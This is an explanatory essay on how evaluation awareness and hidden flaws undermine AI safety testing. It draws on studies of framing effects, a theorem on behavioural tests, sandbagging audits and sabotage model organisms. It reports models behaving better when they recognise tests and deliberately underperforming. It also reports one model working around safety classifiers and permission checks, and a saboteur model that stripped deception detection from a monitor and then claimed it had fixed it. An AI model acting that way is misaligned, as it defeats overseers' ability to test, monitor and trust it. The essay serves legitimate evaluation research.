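Testing four changes of framing on 35 models gave 140 comparisons. After correction for multiple testing, 21 were significant with the AI judge but only one with the keyword search. The effects also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Presenting requests as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B, while claiming that the situation was real or graded lowered it by up to 44 points in some other models.

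Telling these models about a grader and telling them that the situation was real made them safer by similar amounts, with "real" having a slightly larger effect. If they behaved like the chatbot in the example, mentioning the grader should have had the larger effect. Perhaps any sentence suggesting that the answer matters makes a model more careful. The results show that framing affects safety scores, but they don't show that models behave well specifically for tests.

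As a control, Nayan and colleagues sent 120 harmless prompts that were byte-identical across conditions. The measured rates changed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83, which is one prompt in 120. The pipeline therefore does not produce large differences by itself, at least on harmless prompts. This is a weak placebo for the harmful prompts, because a model that reliably answers harmless questions may still refuse a dangerous one on some runs and comply on others. Sending the harmful prompts twice unchanged, and again with an irrelevant sentence of the same length added, would have been closer to the comparison of interest.

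The models that were best at detecting evaluations were the least affected by framing, contrary to the worry that better detection means larger changes in behaviour. The correlation was −0.79, the only significant one of the 15 between the study's measures, and model size did not explain it. Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score can serve as a proxy for safety in deployment. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that detects evaluations well will behave very differently in deployment, or that one that detects them poorly will behave much the same.

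### The newest models

Those models are smaller and older than the ones companies now release. For the newest models, most of the evidence comes from their developers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, reported that the model mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessors, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The card described the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

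The share of tests affected has since risen, at least on Anthropic's scale. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, 43 per cent of the transcripts in an automated audit scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test and linked this to a particular choice the model made.

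The 43 per cent can't replace the 90 per cent in the running example. It excludes transcripts where the model recognised the test but made no choice because of it, so the recognition rate could be much higher. It also covers only audits, and the formula requires a recognition rate for real use too. The choices that recognition influenced were not necessarily safer. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

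This missing estimate matters more than the percentage. Suppose that, without awareness, the model would have misbehaved in a tenth of the 43 per cent of audits where awareness shaped a choice, and that awareness prevented it every time. The audits would then understate the rate of misbehaviour by 4.3 percentage points. If awareness only led the model to comment on an unrealistic email address, the audits would not understate the rate at all.

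Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may point out that it might be in a test but should behave as though the consequences could be real. cheema calls the resulting property *evaluation invariance*. With this property, a and b in the example would be equal, so the test would give the right answer even if the chatbot recognised every prompt.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Even with unlimited prompts, a developer might not be able to establish invariance from a model's answers alone. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the conditions under which this is impossible.

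In the theorem, an *evaluation regime* E is a finite testing procedure, and H_E is the finite set of interactions it can produce. An *alignment hypothesis* θ specifies how a model behaves in every possible interaction, inside and outside the test. Its policy π_θ(a | h, z) gives the probability of action a after interaction h, given a signal z that the model can observe. The model is *evaluation-aware* if its policy depends on a signal that carries some information about whether the regime is E. The signal may be as simple as the wording of a system prompt.

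Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are *behaviourally equivalent* under E if

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that the test could produce

A hypothesis is *verifiable* under E only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include policies that depend on z.
- At least two different hypotheses agree throughout H_E and disagree somewhere outside it.

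Therefore, no test with the regime E can distinguish those two hypotheses from behaviour alone. The probability of any test conversation is a product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies, averaged over the signals the model might receive. Replacing θ with θ′ changes none of these factors, so every dataset is as likely under θ′ as under θ.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which already supplies two hypotheses that the test can't separate. Finite tests of bridges or aircraft have the same limit. Engineers get around it by using physical laws to predict how a beam will behave under untested loads. AI developers have much weaker grounds for assuming that a model will behave outside the test as it does inside.

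The developer's evaluation is an example of such equivalence if the only data are the verdicts. A chatbot that complies with 2.4 per cent of dangerous requests everywhere has the same chance of a harmful verdict on each randomly drawn test prompt as the chatbot that complies with 1 or 15 per cent, depending on whether it recognises a test. More prompts from the same source would not distinguish the two chatbots. The transcripts might distinguish them if the harmful answers were concentrated on the prompts that looked least like a test.

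Santos-Grueiro also limits how far behaviour can differ between test and deployment. The limit is √(2I), where I is the information that the signal carries about which of the two the model is in. For the recognition rates of 90 and 5 per cent, I is about 0.43 (in units where 0.69 would identify a test with certainty). The limit is then 93 percentage points, which excludes hardly anything. With only two possible signals, simple algebra is more informative:

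deployed harm − tested harm = (recognition rate in test − recognition rate in deployment) × (b − a)

Here that is 0.85 × 14, or 11.9 points. A developer can close the gap by making the recognition rates equal or by making the chatbot behave the same in both cases.

### A model trained to switch

To show that such policies can exist in a real language model, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output a label meaning "refuse" under a system prompt that stood for evaluation and "comply" under one that stood for deployment. The model chose the right label for every new request under both prompts, so an evaluator who used only the first prompt would have seen the "refuse" label every time.

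The switch stopped working when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts. Across 2,880 trials, the model gave the intended label in 15.9 per cent. Two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, and 959 of the 960 valid labels were "refuse". The model had learned to respond to particular words in the original prompts.

Santos-Grueiro subtracts the 15.9 per cent from 100 to get a "policy risk gap" of 84 points. The gap is defined only for prompts that signal an evaluation, but the 15.9 per cent includes deployment prompts too. On evaluation prompts alone, the model gave the intended label in 458 of 1,440 trials, or 31.8 per cent, so the gap should be about 68 points. Most of that gap comes from missing labels, so it doesn't measure how often the model would switch to harmful behaviour.

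The demonstration shows that someone with modest equipment can train a model to switch its behaviour when it recognises a test. It doesn't show that ordinary safety training produces such a switch, or how likely it is to. Deliberately flawed models like this one are more useful for testing whether a check works, and this one suggests that rewording the cues would expose a crude switch.

Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and argues that behavioural tests remain useful. They can find violations, measure how well a model stands up to known attacks, and put an upper bound on how often it misbehaves under the tested conditions. A harmful answer in a test still refutes an absence claim, whatever the model would have done elsewhere. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not apply if the evaluator looks inside the model. It also does not apply if the evaluator changes the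 regime, for instance by using test prompts that the model can't tell from real ones.

### Changing the cues

The developer can make the test prompts look more like real requests by adding typing errors, earlier conversation and the system prompt that accompanies customers' messages. If recognition falls from 90 to 50 per cent, harmful compliance rises from 2.4 to 8 per cent. With 1,000 prompts in each version, the increase is nearly six standard errors, so the developer will almost certainly notice it.

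The harm rate rises by 0.14 percentage points for each point that the recognition rate falls. Extending the line to a recognition rate of 5 per cent gives an estimated harm rate in deployment of 14.3 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. This calculation requires the recognition rate for each version but no labels for individual prompts.

If the rewriting removes only a few cues, the check has little statistical power. Lowering recognition to 85 per cent would raise harm to only 3.1 per cent, and a test at the standard 5 per cent significance level, with 1,000 prompts per version, would detect that increase about one time in six. The developer would probably report that the score was stable under realistic rewording. A stable score is reassuring only if there is also evidence that recognition fell substantially.

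Rewriting can also make a request more persuasive, so the developer should run both versions on the untrained chatbot. If the rewriting changed only the cues, the chatbot will comply with 20 per cent of each. Nayan and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators use matched pairs of test-like and deployment-like prompts and check that the two prompts in each pair mean the same thing.

Simply telling the model that the situation is real is a poorer version of this check. The statement may itself look like part of a test, and in the HarmBench experiment it lowered compliance by 5.8 points, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model was safer.

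### Comparing with real use

Testing a model on real requests avoids the need to imitate them, and the differences in behaviour can be large enough to show up in a small sample. If the developer's chatbot complied with 2.4 per cent of dangerous requests in deployment, the chance of seeing seven or more harmful answers in 100 such requests would be only about 1 per cent. If it complied with 14.3 per cent, seven or more would be almost certain.

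Finding those 100 requests is harder than testing the model on them. Dangerous requests are a small part of normal traffic, and a filter will find the blunt ones more easily. Those may also most resemble benchmark prompts, which would make the model look safer than it is. The developer could add a random sample of ordinary traffic, but reviewers would have to read many harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Privacy limits also restrict what they may read, and most of this evidence is available only after release.

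Some developers start by monitoring how their own staff use a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, in internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rarely started other agents with permission checks disabled. These incidents made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception.

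This is evidence about real work, but the 0.01 per cent rate can't be compared directly with a harm rate from an audit. Audit situations are designed to elicit misbehaviour, while most completions in a company's daily work offer little opportunity for it. If only one completion in 1,000 offered a real opportunity, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent would mean that the model misbehaved in a tenth of those cases. A fair comparison would compare rates from matched situations.

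The monitor can also miss things. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model may also behave differently with employees if it can tell from its surroundings that it is working inside the company that made it.

### Reading internal activity

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers have started looking for signs of this inside the model. One method is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Nayan and colleagues trained probes to distinguish test questions from deployment questions, then reworded the questions. The probes still scored 0.98 or higher, but when Gemma 2 9B was asked which questions were which, its accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent.

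So a model can contain the information even when it answers the question badly. But a probe may be responding to traces of the topic or format that remain after the rewording, and the information it detects may never affect whether the model complies. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier work by Devbunova showing that probes trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat mostly track format. Treating every positive result from such a probe as recognition would overestimate a model's awareness of tests.

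Researchers can also translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity and a third to reconstruct that activity from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain some of the original information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported the finding. The researchers need that independent support because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

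Measuring recognition doesn't show how the model would have behaved without it. To find that out, researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with recognition and run the same prompts again. Anthropic described work of this kind in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. If suppression worked perfectly on the developer's chatbot, harmful compliance on the test would rise from 2.4 to 15 per cent, and the developer would learn b directly.

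Such experiments can fail to find an effect because the intervention is too weak. When Nayan and colleagues altered one layer of a model, its ability to detect evaluations hardly changed. Altering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B had a clear effect, while random changes of the same strength did not. A developer who tries to suppress recognition and sees no change in harm should therefore check that recognition fell before concluding that it has no effect on harm.

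The effect in Llama was the opposite of that in the running example. Pushing the model's internal activity towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "deployment" lowered the rate by a similar amount. The model may treat a test as an exercise without consequences. The developer therefore can't safely assume that recognising a test never increases harm. That assumption had raised the lower bound from 0.13 to 2.4 per cent.

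The case for using these tools is getting stronger because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team now focuses on work that can help with safety soon, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer who counts only written mentions of a test will therefore miss more and more cases, the same labelling error that turned 14.3 per cent into 3.5 per cent.

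Anthropic already runs monitors based on internal activity, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can still help choose which transcripts a person should read and which prompts to rewrite, because a second check follows.

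## Checking the check on cases where the answer is known

Someone can only find out how good that second check is by trying it on a case where they already know the answer. Refutation tests also rely on such knowledge, because each one compares a result with an answer the analyst takes to be correct. That answer may be correct only if the causal graph is, only in data the analyst simulated, or only for one version of one model.

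### Correct if the graph is correct

Sharma and colleagues published the formulas behind their mediator example, so we can work out what each test would report. A coin flip decides which rows get the treatment. The mediator m then equals 1 in 95 per cent of treated rows and 5 per cent of untreated ones, and the outcome is 10m plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Treatment therefore raises the average outcome by 10 × 0.90, or 9. (The figure of 10 that Sharma and colleagues give is strictly the effect of the mediator.)

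The analyst believes that m is a confounder and adjusts for it. Among rows with the same m, treated and untreated rows have the same average outcome, so the estimated effect is zero. With 1,000 rows, its standard error is about 0.15. The analyst then runs the three tests:

- Placebo treatment. A shuffled column has no relation to the outcome, so the estimates centre on zero, typically within 0.06 of it.
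- Random common cause. The new column moves the estimate by about 0.005.
- Data subset. Keeping 80 per cent of the rows moves the estimate by about 0.07.

The faulty analysis and the correct one, which leaves m out and estimates an effect of about 9, both pass all three tests. The two estimates are some 60 standard errors apart, but the random column and the subset only check whether an estimate stays about the same, so they support whichever estimate the analyst started with.

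Sharma and colleagues suggest running the analysis under both graphs. That would show that the result depends on the role of m, but not which role m has. Here timing would settle the question, because the mediator m gets its value after the treatment and so can't have influenced who was treated.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI safeguards. Suppose a safeguard makes a chatbot answer dangerous requests briefly, on the theory that a short answer rarely has enough detail to help an attacker. The safeguard cuts the share of long answers from 80 to 10 per cent. With or without it, the grader marks 25 per cent of long answers and 2 per cent of short ones as harmful. The harm rate therefore falls by 16.1 points, from 20.4 to 4.3 per cent.

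An analyst who has heard that AI judges react to answer length might add it to the list of confounders. The estimated effect would drop to zero, and all three tests would pass.

Whether zero is wrong depends on the grader. If long answers contain more dangerous detail, the safeguard works by removing it, and 16.1 is the right figure. If the grader marks answers as harmful because they are long, the safeguard has changed only how the answers look, and zero is right. The table of verdicts and lengths is the same in both cases. The developer could find out which is true with the earlier check on judges, by shortening harmful answers without removing the dangerous detail and then regrading them.

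As a rule of thumb, adjusting only for things the safeguard can't change, such as the length of the *request*, avoids most of this trouble.

### Correct by construction

An analyst who simulates the outcomes knows the true effect and can check whether the estimator finds it. DoWhy has a test that does this. It keeps the real treatments and confounders but replaces the outcome with values from a formula that includes an effect of a chosen size, which the estimator should recover. This test can catch faults that the placebo test can't. For example, a script that always prints zero passes the placebo test but fails this one if the simulated effect is 5.

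The difficulty is choosing a formula that resembles reality. Sharma and colleagues warn that different simulations may rank the same estimators differently. A small invented example shows how this can happen.

A developer has switched on a filter only for requests of difficulty 1. The only unfiltered results are for difficulty 0, where the harm rate is zero, and difficulty 3, where it is 15 per cent. To estimate the filter's effect, the developer needs to know what the harm rate at difficulty 1 would have been without it. One method draws a straight line between the two known points and gets 5 per cent. Another uses the rate at the nearest difficulty and gets zero.

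In a simulation where harm rises steadily with difficulty, the straight line is exactly right and the borrowed figure is 5 points too low. If harm instead begins only above difficulty 2, the borrowed figure is right and the straight line is 5 points too high. Both simulations reproduce every unfiltered result the developer has, so the developer can't use the data to choose between them.

AI developers can solve this problem more easily than most analysts, because they can run requests of difficulty 1 without the filter. Sharma and colleagues ask how much randomised data it would take to validate an estimate from observational data. For a chatbot, a modest amount may be enough. To test the stricter filter that it applied to suspicious accounts, the developer could send a random sample of logged requests through both filters. If the stricter filter appears in the logs to let more harm through,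 but the experiment shows the opposite, the analysis of the logs is wrong, however many refutation tests it passed.

### Drugs that cause nothing

Medical researchers often can't run that experiment, so they look for *negative controls* instead. Suppose they want to use health records to find out whether a drug causes stomach bleeding. They run the same analysis on dozens of other drugs that nobody believes cause bleeding. If the method is sound, about 5 per cent of these drugs should show a significant effect at the usual threshold.

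Martijn Schuemie and colleagues did this for three study designs in 2014 and found many more false alarms than that. They proposed using the false effects to correct the p-value for the drug of interest. If the negative controls have an average false effect of μ, and vary around it by σ more than sampling error would explain, the corrected test statistic is:

z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + standard error²)

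An ordinary p-value accounts only for sampling error, while the corrected one also accounts for the bias this type of analysis tends to produce. Fowler and Hall used 593 elections without shark attacks for much the same purpose.

An AI developer could build a similar set from comparisons in which nothing of substance changed, such as tests of the same chatbot in two different weeks, on two servers, or with two batches of prompts by different writers. Suppose 30 such comparisons show an average fall in harm of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2 points beyond sampling error. A new filter then appears to reduce harm by 4 points, with a standard error of 1. The ordinary p-value is below 0.0001. Correcting for the average fall and the extra variation gives a z of 3/√5, or 1.3, and a p-value of 0.18.

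Larger effects remain clear after the correction. The 17.6-point fall in the earlier example, with its standard error of 1.35, would still be almost seven standard deviations from what the controls produce.

The correction depends on how well the controls are chosen. Thirty runs of the same prompts on the same afternoon would measure little besides sampling noise. Batches of prompts by different writers would be more useful, because they would show how much the difficulty of the prompts tends to vary, which shuffled labels can't. The developer would also have to choose changes that are inert, which rules out many forms of fine-tuning and steering. If all 30 comparisons used the untrained chatbot, none would contain an error that arises only when a trained chatbot recognises a test.

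Negative controls show how often a check raises a false alarm, but measuring how often it misses a real flaw requires *positive controls*, where a flaw is known to be present. Kaur calculates how much these error rates matter when a campaign of attacks fails against a new model. If the campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, its failure divides the odds that the new model is unsafe by nine. About 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would provide the same amount of evidence when the harm rates being compared are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. If the campaign succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models instead of 10, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5.

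The attack's high success rate therefore means little without the second figure. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with known flaws but almost never report how often their procedures find those flaws.

### Correct for one version of a model

A chatbot's harm rate carries over from one test to another less readily than a result for a drug, which stays the same molecule from year to year. Kaur points out that the rate depends jointly on the model, how the testers elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling procedure. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

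A developer therefore needs a new measurement after giving the model a web browser, replacing the grader or retraining the model. Retraining also casts doubt on any check that the developer validated on the old version. A check that works on one training run can fail on another that follows the same recipe. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, found that probes meant to detect deliberate underperformance flagged 99 per cent of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models. Probes trained with better-matched controls met a preset standard on only one of five new training runs.

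False positives also depend on the base model, so a result from one model may not hold for another. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) to models that nobody had trained to sandbag. Gemma 3 27B and two open models from OpenAI gave no false positives. Llama 3.3 70B gave three, including a claim that its training had taught it to imitate a weaker model in tests, and Llama 3.1 8B gave six.

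With little effort, an evaluator can run a positive control on the model under test by telling it to underperform and seeing whether the check responds. If the check doesn't respond, a clean result on that model is very weak evidence that the model isn't underperforming. If it does respond, some doubt remains, because underperforming on instruction may leave different traces from underperforming through training.

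### Hiding a flaw and sending in auditors

For a more realistic positive control, researchers train a harmful or hidden behaviour into a model, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. They call such a model a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that no behavioural test can catch every model that behaves well only when tested, so researchers need experiments to measure what share a check does catch.

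In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the reward models used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent did the auditing and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

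Other audits have also included harmless models, so that auditors couldn't succeed by flagging every model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared two models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and three harmless ones. The password let the red team confirm that the underperforming models could still perform well. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions.

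Sheshadri and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with 56 models. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in four different ways, then had an AI agent investigate the models with various tools.

| Audit | Flaws found | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training was allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
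| Taylor and colleagues, with training allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human with AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with chat only | In 35.5% of runs | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, agent with best tool | In 58.0% of runs | None included |

### How the blue team lost

In the sandbagging audit, the blue team first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. It rated each harmless model more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging, though it may have exaggerated because the game's rules required confident answers. The team suspected harmless models more often than sandbagging ones, so the check's size exceeded its power, although five models are too few to say by how much.

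One of the harmless models, called Yew, was an almost perfect negative control. The red team made it by adding layers that did nothing to Llama 3.1 8B, so that it looked like a bigger model. The blue team had the original Llama for comparison and knew that the original was harmless, but still gave Yew a 95 per cent chance of sandbagging. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size and took ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, to be deliberate.

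In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single worked solution raised its scores sharply, and the team identified it as a sandbagger. But the team lowered its estimate for Oak, the other sandbagger, from 93 to 49 per cent. Oak sandbagged only on one set of hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time before training it on those. The researchers later found that one worked solution would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

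Harmless models also improved with this training. One, Baobab, gained 10 points on a difficult science test, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer could train a model on a correct example and then measure its ability, without deciding whether the earlier low score was deliberate. This requires correct examples of the same task, since training Oak on other tasks did not help.

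The probes did better than the blue team realised. They pointed to Cedar across many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on it. They also reacted to double negatives, a harmless habit the red team had trained into two of the models. The blue team ran a positive control by telling each model to underperform and checking that the probe's scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team discarded its probe. This was the right decision, because the probe's scores turned out to be no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it wasn't.

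DoWhy's tests would not have distinguished Cedar from Yew either. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, so both models would get similar low scores, and would get them again on random subsets of the data. Those scores would support a claim that the model lacks some dangerous ability in both cases, even though the claim would be true only of Yew.

### Evidence lost in the average

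Treutlein and colleagues made no effort to hide their saboteurs, and some of the sabotage was blatant. One model, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, edited the code so that the monitor no longer looked for deception, then reported that it had fixed the problem. An auditing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

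In its report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually described the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but these were easy to miss among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The other two saboteurs had average scores no worse than the harmless models. Resampling the transcripts would have reproduced those averages, but Bowman found the evidence of sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

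The choice of harmless models also mattered. They misbehaved more than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the harmless models had behaved as well as released ones, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all the saboteurs. A detection rate measured against well-behaved controls may therefore be too optimistic for a company whose new models are still erratic.

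### The same flaw, easier or harder to find

Average success rates in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the models were trained. Auditors succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had lighter training in concealment, but in only 22.2 per cent on models that learned from demonstrations and had stronger training in concealment. On this harder group, the auditing agent did worse with nine of the twelve added tools than with plain conversation. One tool that steered models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

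Sheshadri and colleagues give the agent ten guesses per run and count the run as a success if any guess is right. They include no harmless models, so their figures measure detection but not false alarms. It would also be useful to know how well a null agent does, meaning one that always lists ten common chatbot failings without looking at the model. Such an agent would sometimes be right about flattery.

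Detection can also depend on the form of the flaw. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a statistic that looks for answer patterns at odds with a model's overall score, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. At a threshold that falsely flags 10 per cent of 171 genuine models, the statistic flagged 80 to 100 per cent of runs in which a model underperformed on selected questions. When the model underperformed evenly across all questions, it flagged 18, 20 or 70 per cent, depending on how the prompt framed the task. This makes sense, because a model that does somewhat worse on everything looks like a weaker model. At an 18 per cent detection rate, a pass raises the odds that the model performed honestly by a factor of only 1.1.

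### Are planted flaws too easy?

Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a model on data about one subject, which can leave traces that a naturally acquired flaw would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of 33 such models with that of their originals on random web text. The differences revealed the subject of the training. In a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, for example, they were related to cooking even when the text had nothing to do with food. An agent that could see these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

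If all planted flaws are this easy to read, a high detection rate may just mean that the researchers left obvious clues. The study found that mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the marks.

Later results are less clear-cut. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models. They used several training methods, which they adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks using tools that included an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

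The oracle identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in models given ordinary training, but only 16.3 per cent of the time in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. When the researchers built the quirk into a broader stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, the figure was about 11 per cent. So the strength of a behaviour is a poor predictor of how easily a tool will detect it.

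Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than the earlier study had suggested. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. The ranking of training methods also changed between base models, and Szablewski and colleagues advise against assuming that a tool validated on one base model will work on another.

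Careless training can also make a flaw *harder* to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models trained to follow a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. The training had taught them to answer with only "yes" or "no". When someone asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no reason, so an auditor couldn't learn anything by asking. Among 19 of the quirky models from the other study, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with one simple tool (correlation 0.76), so more realistic models are not always harder tests.

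The sandbagging audit may have been unrealistically hard in another respect. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither had to reason in writing about when to do it. A model that began sandbagging on its own might have to plan, and a monitor reading its reasoning could notice. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the audit may have been unrealistically easy, because such a model might resist attempts to draw out its abilities, and their password-locked models did not.

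Defenders of planted flaws argue that a check has failed if it misses one. They are right if the check is claimed to find every flaw of this kind, since Cedar alone is a counterexample. Missing Cedar is weaker evidence that the check would miss accidental flaws, because Cedar's makers were trying to defeat the blue team. A developer worried about deliberate concealment, by a person or by the model, should still treat the miss as a real failure.

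When a method is tested on known cases, a success proves less than a failure. The blue team practised on simpler models before the final game. It caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms about three harmless models. Anyone judging the team's methods by that trial would have expected a good result in the final game. Likewise, the audit at Anthropic is good evidence that auditors can catch a model that doesn't try to hide its sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues claim no more than that, and propose that the next tests use subtler saboteurs and ones that recognise when they are being tested.

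Most of these audits are also very small. At 95 per cent confidence, an audit that finds three saboteurs out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, and one that clears two harmless models out of two could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent. To show a detection rate above 90 per cent with the same confidence, auditors would have to catch 29 flawed models in a row. Even then, the figure would apply only to flaws like the ones in those models, since nobody has a list of natural flaws from which to draw a random sample.
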